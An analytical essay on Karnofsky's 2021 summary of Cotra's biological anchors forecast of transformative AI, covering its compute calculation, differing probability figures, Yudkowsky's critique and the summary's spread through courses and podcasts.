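# Karnofsky's summary of the biological anchors forecast: its probabilities, its readers and its record

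## What the 2021 summary said and how the calculation works

The biological anchors method is a way of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will become powerful enough to transform the world. The forecaster starts from the computing power of the human brain, estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI of comparable ability, and then estimates the year when someone could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report. "TAI" stands for transformative AI.

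In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky summarised the report for lay readers of his blog, Cold Takes, in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He called it "Bio Anchors" for short and said it was the forecast he found most informative. He gave its estimated probability of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He disclosed in a footnote that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy at the time. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credited Cotra with predicting the current AI boom but no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible.

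### Why the foundation wanted a date

Open Philanthropy funds work on reducing the risks of AI, among other causes. In his earlier walk-through of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander put the foundation's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Its beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive could therefore affect many grants. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the most important question was whether there was a convincing case that transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. The year 2036 comes from Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Cotra called the exact deadline a little arbitrary.

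With such a case, the foundation would put more money into AI relative to other threats. It could also make narrower bets, because its staff could guess which institutions would build the technology and what kind of software they would use. Cotra thought slower projects, such as working with high-school students or trying to influence political parties, would have looked better if the earliest plausible date had been decades later. She also told Filan that the question was "persuasion relevant", since a good story about early arrival would help win other people's support.

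Karnofsky's post brought the argument to a wider public as part of his "Most Important Century" series, which argues that this century could decide humanity's long-run future. In the collected edition, Cold Takes' *Most important century*, the early chapters cover digital copies of people and why today's economic growth cannot go on for long, and the later ones cover AI. The Bio Anchors post is one of four that condense hundreds of pages of technical reports into an estimate of the year transformative AI will arrive, and an earlier year would strengthen his case for preparing now.

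### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focuses on one form of it, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems would have to match a person at learning science from teachers and textbooks, and then advance it by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers.

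Cotra defines transformative AI as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She takes this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She defined it by its effect to avoid arguments about whether a machine can have feelings, or whether one program or many would do the work. The drawback is that nobody can estimate the cost of an effect, so she estimated the cost of a single trained model instead, one general enough that many copies working everywhere would bring about the change.

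The two targets overlap but are not identical. An AI that sped up growth by taking over ordinary office work might pass Cotra's test and still fall short of PASTA. Karnofsky uses Cotra's dates for both targets.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. The central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sceptics object that a lot of computation may go on inside neurons. Cotra answers that there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so each neuron would have to do an enormous amount of computation to change the total. She still allowed for an error of a factor of about a hundred.

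She then multiplied by ten to allow for inefficiency. Human designs tend to be worse than natural ones. An eye, for example, is smaller and sharper than a camera and takes fewer resources to make. This alone would suggest a model about a hundred times bigger than the brain, but a transformative model would not need every human ability, which reduces the figure about tenfold. Her central figure for the model is therefore 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

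Karnofsky explains the same step by comparing sizes. A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and he treats one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. By that measure, the human brain has about 100 trillion parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion, or about 0.2% of that. A house mouse has about a trillion synapses, so GPT-3 was less than a fifth the size of a mouse's brain. The comparison gives lay readers a simple explanation of why AI systems in 2021 could do surprising things but still fell far short of people.

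The summary also leaves out a step. Karnofsky writes that the model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, but Cotra applied the tenfold allowance to computation per second. She then divided by about 30 to get the number of parameters, because each parameter in an ordinary network is used in several operations a second at human speed. Her central count is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and multiplying Karnofsky's 100 trillion by ten gives more than three times that many.

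The computation needed to train a network depends on the task as well as the network's size. A network learns a task by attempting it a huge number of times, and every attempt takes computation. The horizon length is the amount of thinking in one attempt. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of material a person gets through in a second. Telling a cat from a dog takes about one subjective second. Writing a scientific paper may take months, so a million attempts at it would take far more computation than a million attempts at telling cats from dogs.

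Long tasks can sometimes be split into short ones, though. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to add a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step. Cotra's example is the video game DOTA. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

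Nobody knew in 2020 how far this would carry over to science. Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. In one of her toy calculations, a fixed share of the training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and more than four years if it is 20%.

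Cotra puts the pieces together in one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation per subjective second and H is the horizon length. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of attempts needed to train the model, with K and α estimated from how existing models learn. She put α at around 0.8. At that value, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about six times as many attempts to train. Each attempt also takes ten times as much computation, so the total computation rises about sixtyfold.

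With a horizon of 32 seconds, for instance, one attempt takes 10¹⁶ × 32, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's median for the whole run is 10³¹ FLOP, so the run would include about 3 × 10¹³ attempts. The check is rough because she used wide probability distributions instead of single values.

### Six anchors and their weights

An anchor is a hypothesis, drawn from biology, about how much computation the training would need. Three of Cotra's six anchors, the neural-network anchors, apply the formula above and differ only in horizon length. The genome anchor also uses the formula, but takes the number of parameters from the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA and assumes a horizon of years.

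The other two anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds in a person's first 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied that by about a thousand because machines learn much less efficiently than children. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm.

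She also ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She gave amounts below that level a probability of zero and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

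Each weight in the table is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the smallest training run that would work with 2020 methods. The costs assume that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. That price comes from Alexander's walk-through and also fits Cotra's figures for AlphaStar.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Cost at 2020 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human upbringing, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | 5% |
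| Short horizon | Attempts of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | $10¹⁴ | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters from human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | $3 × 10¹⁶ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Attempts of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | $3 × 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Attempts with a median of about 1 year | 10³⁸ | $10²¹ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | $10²⁴ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | – | 10% |

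The figures above come from Cotra's report, and other accounts differ. Some summaries count four anchors because they treat the neural-network anchors as one, and some swap the short-horizon and long-horizon weights. Alexander gives lower, rounder totals for the neural networks.

Karnofsky puts the price of the full run at about a million trillion dollars in 2021, for a model whose every attempt takes days, weeks or months. At the 2020 price, that sum buys 10³⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than the medium-horizon median and a thousand times less than the long-horizon one. His round number fairly represents the middle of Cotra's range but gives little idea of its width. She told Filan that her model's answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

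### From a training run to a year

A million trillion dollars is far more than the wealth of the world, so the date depends on how fast the cost falls and spending rises. Cotra projected three trends, and Alexander gives her numbers. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, although it had lately been taking three to four. For algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, she started from a study of image recognition in which the requirement had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to two to three years, reasoning that progress is easier in a well-understood field, but the slower pace turned out to be an error. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of a country's GDP.

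For example, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. If algorithms improve about tenfold a decade, the requirement drops to 3 × 10³² by 2040. Computing prices have halved eight times by then, so $100 billion, roughly what Cotra expected someone might spend that year, buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the requirement. By 2050 the requirement is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and $100 billion buys 4 × 10³¹, which is enough to pay for the training run.

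Cotra made this comparison for each year across the whole range of possible requirements. The probability she plots for a given year is the share of that range that the biggest budget could cover that year. She assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if none of the anchors is right.

Alexander tried changing the inputs. He raised the weight on the lifetime anchor, cut the spending ceiling tenfold, lowered economic growth, sped up algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in prices. The median date moved by only about 13 years. Some of these changes pull in opposite directions, so the small shift is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Alexander was uneasy that methods with such wide error bars kept giving dates near 2050, which other forecasters already favoured.

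### What the summary simplified

Karnofsky says he concentrates on the neural-network anchors because they drive most of the result. This choice is reasonable, since they carry 65% of the weight. He briefly discusses the evolution anchor and calls it very conservative, because machine learning works much faster than natural selection. He does not explain the lifetime anchor, which appears only as a line on the chart, although it requires a thousand times less compute than any other anchor and so produces the earliest dates.

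Karnofsky makes a larger simplification when he suggests reading the chart's vertical axis as roughly the probability that transformative AI exists by a given year, though he mentions that the report has more nuance. Cotra calculated the probability that somebody could afford the computation for one particular kind of training run, and told Filan that she used this as a proxy. Transformative AI could come sooner if many specialised systems together had the same effect before any single model could, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or the training environments. She thought such outside factors added considerable uncertainty, though less than there was within her forecasting model.

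When Cotra announced her report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In the report, she asked readers, for the time being, not to share it by just posting key graphics on social media. Karnofsky gave the context she wanted, over several thousand words, but anyone who looked only at the chart and the three percentages would miss it.

### Too aggressive or too conservative

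Karnofsky cautioned that the method depends on many uncertain estimates and had received nothing like the decades of expert scrutiny behind climate models. He valued it because its assumptions are explicit, so people can argue about each one and test it over time. He suggested watching whether models grow as fast as projected, and whether they are more or less capable than animals with brains of similar size.

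Karnofsky most often heard the objection that the dates are too early because today's kind of AI can never learn everything a human does. On this view, it matches patterns without understanding them, and no amount of training will change that. Karnofsky was unconvinced. He argued that human reasoning also tends to break down in unfamiliar settings, and that the critics had not defined "true reasoning" well enough to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. He added that even if some breakthrough is missing, the forecast is too early only if researchers fail to find it over several decades, with large amounts of money and talent entering the field.

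He took more seriously the objection that computing power may not be the bottleneck. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and, hardest of all, find a way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at something like original science. That last step might prove too difficult. He replied that plentiful computing power would give people strong incentives, and decades, to solve the remaining problems. This is plausible, but nothing in the calculation itself supports it.

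Several considerations point the other way. Engineers might combine training with ordinary programming, or discover far more efficient learning methods. Karnofsky thought it most likely that AI would spread through the economy well before PASTA. Businesses would then adapt many systems to real tasks, and somebody might combine them to automate science without one extremely expensive training run. Weaker AI could also earn the money for larger models, or help make computing cheaper. Some reviewers also thought Cotra's horizon lengths were too long, and shorter ones would reduce the estimated amount of computing needed for training.

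Cotra thought the model was probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than 50 years out. Karnofsky thought it was more likely to be too conservative overall, and he was sure it was too conservative about horizon length. Yet he did not make his own dates earlier, because he preferred to err on the side of caution when making claims this large. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, he put the 50% date at 2060, five years later than the date he reported for the biological anchors method.

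## The probabilities in the texts and the dispute over what they meant

Karnofsky's 2060 is one of several dates given for the biological anchors forecast, and the published percentages also differ. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave her report's result as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median date (the year by which the chance reaches 50%) of about 2050. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists her model's output as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Participants in a 2022 "red-teaming" challenge, an exercise in looking for flaws in someone else's argument, took the report's 2036 figure to be 18%. The 10% that Karnofsky quoted is older than all of these and comes from his *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His full set of personal estimates comes from *AI Timelines*, a post that followed the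 Bio Anchors summary with an overview of all his evidence.

| Estimate | By 2036 | Median date | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | at least 10% | – | – |
| Bio Anchors, in Karnofsky's 2021 summary | over 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own view, 2021 | over 10% | about 2060 | about two in three |
| Bio Anchors, as Cotra gave it in 2022 | about 15% | about 2050 | – |
| Bio Anchors, as the red-teamers read it | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
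| Bio Anchors, as Epoch AI lists it | – | 2052 | 78% |

The median dates for Bio Anchors differ mainly because of rounding. A reader who checked Cotra's spreadsheet found that the probability passes 50% in 2053. Cotra rounded down to 2050 and Karnofsky rounded up to 2055. His "more than 10%" for 2036 is accurate but loose, since the model reaches 10% in 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's walk-through.

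The gap between 15% and 18% is small compared with Cotra's uncertainty. In the report she wrote that anything from about 2% to about 45% might be defensible for 2036. Her most aggressive plausible median was about 2040 and her most conservative about 2090. She later added that her personal probabilities had fluctuated, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or if the question had been framed differently.

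### The 10% came first

Karnofsky's 2016 post gave the background to Open Philanthropy's decision to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without this view, Open Philanthropy would probably still have made AI a focus area, but would not have given it such a high priority.

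Karnofsky had little data. In the survey he found most useful, from 2014, leading researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, and he put more weight on long technical discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends of his and early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. Much of his evidence came from undocumented conversations, so he did not expect the post to convince many people.

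Karnofsky had also looked at attempts to predict when AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. He concluded that affordable computers might already match it, and that the comparison had very limited use for forecasting what AI could do. Cotra's report improved on those attempts by estimating the cost of training a brain-sized model as well as the cost of running one.

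Bio Anchors therefore tested Karnofsky's 10% figure rather than producing it. The test could have undermined the figure, but Cotra's best guess was above 10%. However, her defensible range for the same year also extended far below 10%, so the result only moderately supports his earlier judgement.

Karnofsky had also changed what he was forecasting. In 2016 he counted AI that could do the work of human scientists, AI that could do most of the world's jobs at a similar cost to people, and AI-based surveillance or weapons that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution had. By 2021 he was focused mainly on PASTA, which is close to the first of these. A narrower category of AI should be less likely to arrive by a given date, though five years of progress in AI could have offset this.

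### From "mild surprise" to 50%

In 2021 Karnofsky drew on several studies besides Bio Anchors, including a survey of AI researchers and an Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors". The report deliberately ignores how AI works. It estimates the chance that people will build transformative AI from how long they have been trying without succeeding, and from how many researchers and how much computation they have devoted to it.

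He also cited two studies of economic growth. One extrapolates from the long-run history of the world economy and implies growth of more than 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. The other finds no good reason in economics to rule out transformative AI this century. A review of past AI forecasts finds that people often exaggerate how overexcited the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were. These three studies counter the charge that the idea is too strange to take seriously, but they give no probability for transformative AI.

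Karnofsky did not state how much weight he gave each study. The simple average of the three probabilities for 2100 in the table below is about 57%, ten points below his own figure. He evidently gave the semi-informative priors less weight than the other two. He used them mainly to argue that the history of AI is short and investment is rising fast, so an early success should not be too surprising.

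| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors, in Karnofsky's summary | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | at least 10% | about 50% | about two in three |
| Range he could sympathise with | 10% to 50% | 25% to 75% | one in three to 90% |

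The ranges in the bottom row come from another 2021 post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky started from how surprised he would be if transformative AI had not arrived by a given date. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if it had not arrived by 2060, because by then, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he reduced the figure to 50% here because he thought that people making such a large claim carried a significant burden of proof.

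Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three and said he would be significantly surprised if it had not arrived by then. By that date, he reasoned, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done, and more time would have passed since his forecast than had passed between the first programmable digital computers and the forecast. He did not explain how much of a discount the two-in-three figure includes.

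The discount makes his estimate harder to interpret because it reflects how extraordinary the claim is, rather than any particular obstacle that would delay AI. One reader of the Bio Anchors summary objected that for someone preparing for a danger, the cautious assumption is that it will arrive early. In giving 50%, Karnofsky is cautious about what he asks readers to believe, which may not be the right kind of caution for deciding how soon to act.

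### The views he found hard to understand

Karnofsky treated his ranges as limits on reasonable disagreement. He could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2060 at 25% or 75%, but he would struggle to understand anyone outside that range. For 2036, his own estimate was at the very bottom of the range, and he had little sympathy for anyone below 10%.

He set the floor at 10% because Cotra had described concrete ways developers could afford the necessary training by 2036, and some AI researchers he knew thought even those training runs were larger than necessary. He also thought profitable AI products might attract more investment, which would speed up research and lead to more products. He set the ceiling at 50% because he thought every story about arrival by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. If the training had to use long tasks, there would probably be too little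 computing power, and even with enough of it, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments.

The floors are higher than his own evidence would suggest. The semi-informative priors fall below them at all three dates, and the range Cotra considered defensible for 2036 went down to 2%. A reasonable defence is that anyone who relies only on the priors ignores everything known about AI. But the floors then depend heavily on the argument from computing power, which critics soon attacked.

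### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), who had been writing about advanced AI since he was a teenager, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters who started from biology, ending with Open Philanthropy.

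Yudkowsky begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around then. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which reached his target in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with it. Yudkowsky thinks the error was to forecast a date from the one quantity that is easy to graph. The date also depends on how quickly people learn to build AI and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, and nobody can plot either of those.

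He also argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that almost nothing about one can be inferred from the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing computing power seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

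Bio Anchors allows for better methods by assuming that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky did not believe that a steady rate of improvement could account for the invention of new methods. He argued that the same rate, projected backwards, implies that researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI result of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 they could train neural networks only a few layers deep, and had no standard way of turning much more computation into better results. He expected that if AGI arrived around 2040, its makers would use a method unknown in 2021. This is his strongest point against reading Cotra's median as a prediction, because her calculation is based on a method that developers may never use.

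Yudkowsky's best-known jibe is that the forecast fits Platt's law, the half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. The rule is named after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's report appeared in 2020 with a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that its uncertain inputs had been adjusted, perhaps unknowingly, until the answer sounded reasonable. The coincidence of dates cannot establish that, but the warning is fair for a model with so many unmeasurable inputs.

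Near the end, his imaginary opponents ask whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound, meaning a date by which AGI should probably have arrived because even an inefficient way of building it would be affordable. He replies that the inefficient way would probably not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models far surpassed GPT-3, and in 2026 Astral Codex Ten credited Cotra's report with being right about scaling.

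The opponents then point out an inconsistency. If the method might not work even with all that computing power, the true date could be later than 2050, so he cannot also say that the estimate is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He replies that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and that he has separate reasons for thinking 2050 is too late. After this concession, his essay is a case for ignoring the calculation, but it gives much less reason to prefer an earlier date.

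### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on 23 December 2021 that most of the essay attacked the assumption that developers would build transformative AI with the methods of 2020, which Cotra had not assumed. She had argued that once her route became affordable, somebody would plausibly take either that route or a cheaper one. An unknown better method would therefore make transformative AI arrive sooner, and the calculation could still serve as a soft upper bound on the arrival date.

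This answers the objection about future methods if the expensive route would work. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would, and neither had decisive evidence in 2021. Karnofsky took the proposition that Yudkowsky had called tentative and probably false, modified it slightly, and called it "tentative and probably true". He thought something not too far from GPT's design was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

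On Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less after reading the same report. He also doubted that past forecasts fitted the law. A reader who put a trend line through them found that it predicted a date more than 30 years off. When the reader left out forecasts for dates after 2100, the fit was much better and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The pattern justifies some suspicion of Cotra's number, but is too loose to show that it came from habit.

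Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. He argued that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, the forecast was impressively close compared with the common view that nothing of the kind was coming. It would look even better if AI arrived as early as Yudkowsky expected. The argument is partly circular because it judges an old forecast by newer forecasts of the same event. Karnofsky concluded only that resembling Moravec's forecast was not a serious mark against Bio Anchors, and acknowledged that this did not show Bio Anchors to be correct.

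### Can an upper bound also be a best guess?

In his August summary, Karnofsky had called Bio Anchors the best available method for a "best guess estimate". A best guess at the median should be as likely to be too early as too late, whereas an upper bound should usually be too late. Karnofsky wrote in the bounding post that the method does not pinpoint the most likely year, because it leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

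Cotra's report already contained the idea of a bound, so Karnofsky did not invent it to escape criticism. She wrote that her probabilities should be too low because other routes exist, but she also listed distortions that pushed them up, and concluded that they were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate". The two descriptions are compatible if these corrections roughly cancel out. Karnofsky reasons similarly, starting with 60% to 65% by 2060 and subtracting enough for the burden of proof to reach 50%. But nobody had measured the corrections, so whether they cancel is a matter of judgement.

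Whether the forecast is read as a central estimate or an upper bound affects what would count against it. If transformative AI arrived in 2032, a central estimate in the early 2050s would look much too late, but an upper bound at the same date would still be correct. Readers who saw only the percentages in the summary had good reason to take them as a central estimate.

A soft upper bound also supports only the lower limits of Karnofsky's ranges. If an inefficient route becomes affordable by 2060, that is a reason to think a 10% chance of transformative AI by then is too low, but not that a 90% chance is too high, because there may be a quicker route. Karnofsky set his ceiling at 75% because he felt that transformative AI was not imminent and that a higher probability would be overconfident for an event 40 years away. He based his ceiling for 2036 partly on the cost of training with long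 tasks, although he had said in the summary that Cotra treated such tasks too conservatively.

Karnofsky came close to accepting this in his reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that Bio Anchors gives no positive reason to change your mind if you expect AI soon on other grounds. His case against early dates was mostly that he had seen no strong arguments for them, and that the burden of proof lay with those who believed in them. The 50% limit for 2036 was therefore the least well supported of his six limits, though he stated it as firmly as the others.

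### Different targets and a shared source

The red-teamers broadly approved of Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*. They found that he had reported the technical studies accurately and that his forecasts were reasonable. Their main complaints were that he had not explained how he combined the studies or defined transformative AI concretely enough for anyone to compare them.

The survey, for example, asked about human-level machine intelligence, while Cotra's target was an economic transformation. Karnofsky said in a footnote that all the probabilities generally referred to something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should if anything be too low for PASTA. He did not think the difference was a major issue. The red-teamers wanted a justification, since the difference could be large. His claim is also doubtful for Bio Anchors, because AI could meet Cotra's definition without being able to automate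 science, in which case her probabilities would be too high for PASTA.

The red-teamers also tried to check his numbers by fitting curves to three of the studies. This gave probabilities between 8% and 25% for 2036, between 11% and 42% for 2060, and between 18% and 80% for 2100. They judged Karnofsky's forecasts to be in line with these results, although his 50% for 2060 is above the range for that year. The mismatch is probably due more to their method than to his estimate. They fitted the curves only to the figures for 2036 and 2100, so the exercise is a reasonable check on his forecasts for those years but a poor one for 2060. The curves for Bio Anchors, for example, give about 40% by 2060, even though Cotra's own median was 2050.

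They also noted that six of the nine main studies he cited came from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky disclosed this and repeated that he was its co-CEO. The foundation had commissioned outside reviews of several reports, including a review of Bio Anchors by machine learning researchers. It had not done so for the study that projects economic growth from history or for the review of past AI forecasts. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and said there was no field of experts on the question. He did not think people should wait for one, and hoped that publicising the argument would attract critics who could find its flaws.

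The outside reviews reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in 2016, partly because Karnofsky believed the 10% figure, and its staff later produced most of the analysis that supported him. When Cotra released her draft in 2020, she cautioned that its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Karnofsky, the foundation's co-CEO, published them on his personal blog the following year, and readers had to work out how far the foundation endorsed the numbers.

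## Records of who read the summary and repeated its numbers

In late 2021 the organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course on the risks of advanced AI, made Karnofsky's Bio Anchors post one of four core readings for the first week. The course came from a Cambridge group within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Participants met weekly in groups of four to six, spent eight weeks on the readings and then did a project.

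The cohort before that had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. They had enrolled before this version of the reading list, so the figures show the size of the course when it adopted the post, not how many people read it. The organisers estimated that the post took 30 minutes to read, making it the longest of the four core readings and more than a third of the week's total.

Richard Ngo, who compiled the curriculum, kept the post as a core reading in 2022. He introduced Cotra's report as the most comprehensive on its topic. He wrote that it concluded that training brain-sized networks to do highly impactful tasks would probably be feasible within four decades, though the estimate was highly uncertain. The word "feasible" describes Cotra's result more accurately than the post does, because she calculated when somebody could afford the training.

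Ngo also asked participants not to let the reading on timelines dominate their discussions, because most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive. He suggested that they consider what evidence would change their expectations. If their answers had been collected before and after the reading, they would have been good evidence of whether the post persuaded anyone. Its inclusion on the reading list shows only that the organisers asked people to read it.

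He added that the forecast was fairly consistent with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. Karnofsky was more guarded about that survey. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said the researchers did not seem to have thought very hard and had given much later dates when the question was worded differently. The week's optional readings included work on trends in computing and algorithms, but neither Yudkowsky's essay nor Alexander's review, so the full reading list for that week omitted the best-known criticism of the method.

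### What replaced the post, and who else assigned it

The post seems to have stayed on the list for about a year. Reynolds's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, include Alexander's 2022 review of Cotra's report in the first week's materials, but not Karnofsky's post. Reynolds took the course in 2021 and later received offers of paid work as a facilitator. He labelled some other items as his own additions but not Alexander's review, so the organisers probably made the change.

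The 2023 participants therefore learned about Cotra's forecast from Alexander, a writer outside Open Philanthropy. He had worked through the report himself, and he discussed Yudkowsky's objections alongside it. Karnofsky could not have discussed those objections in August 2021, because Yudkowsky published them four months later. Alexander's subtitle called the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", which is much less encouraging than Karnofsky's description of it as the most informative forecast he knew.

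CUEA, the effective altruism group at Columbia University, also assigned Karnofsky's post, in an undated syllabus that cites work from 2022. Members had to read the post before their first meeting and could leave after the second week, so it reached people who never finished the programme. The syllabus links to AGI Safety Fundamentals for project ideas and shares several of its readings, so the Columbia organisers may well have copied the choice from there. If they did, the two reading lists reflect little more than one person's judgement.

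CUEA described the post as an approach to predicting "when we will have AGI", although the glossary in the same syllabus says that transformative AI need not be AGI. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, which gives his own estimates and the other evidence behind them, was optional. A student who did only the required reading would have seen the report's 80% for 2100 but not Karnofsky's lower figure of two in three.

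People could also learn about the report without reading anything by Karnofsky. Cotra had discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2021, seven months before his summary, and she talked to Filan the same year. Alexander then wrote about it on his popular blog. A later writer who mentions Bio Anchors may have learned of it from any of these sources, so mentions of the forecast are poor evidence of the summary's reach. The median a writer quotes is sometimes a clue to the source, because Karnofsky rounded it to 2055 and Cotra to 2050.

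### What podcast listeners heard

Karnofsky also released the "Most Important Century" series as audio recordings and as a PDF. Both include the Bio Anchors chapter, but it comes well into a long series, and some people will have stopped before reaching it. Many others would have come across the argument in interviews, where Karnofsky had to condense it much further.

The 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky was the most detailed of three. Its host, Rob Wiblin, had seen the posts in advance and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was one of his organisation's biggest funders. The other two interviews were by Ezra Klein for the New York Times in October 2021 (*Transcript*) and by Dwarkesh Patel for his own podcast in January 2023 (*Holden Karnofsky*).

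| Audience | Version of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Course participants in 2022, from Ngo | Training will probably be feasible within four decades |
| Listeners to 80,000 Hours | The estimates point to this century, and tend to fall well before its end |
| Listeners to Klein | "More likely than not this century" |
| Listeners to Patel | "More than 50-50" this century |

In interviews, Karnofsky described the forecast as "more likely than not this century" without giving specific years. This matched his written estimate of a two in three chance by 2100. But he had also put the chance at 50% by 2060, and a listener who heard only the interview phrase could reasonably have imagined a median date near 2100. His view therefore sounded less urgent in the interviews than in his posts.

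Wiblin chose not to go through the timelines again because Cotra had already covered them on his show. Karnofsky gave a short version anyway, comparing the largest models with animal brains and listing the training runs that Cotra expected to become affordable this century. He told 80,000 Hours that the projections of computing power were among the parts of the model that most needed improvement, because they came from a simple curve rather than a study of how much chips could improve.

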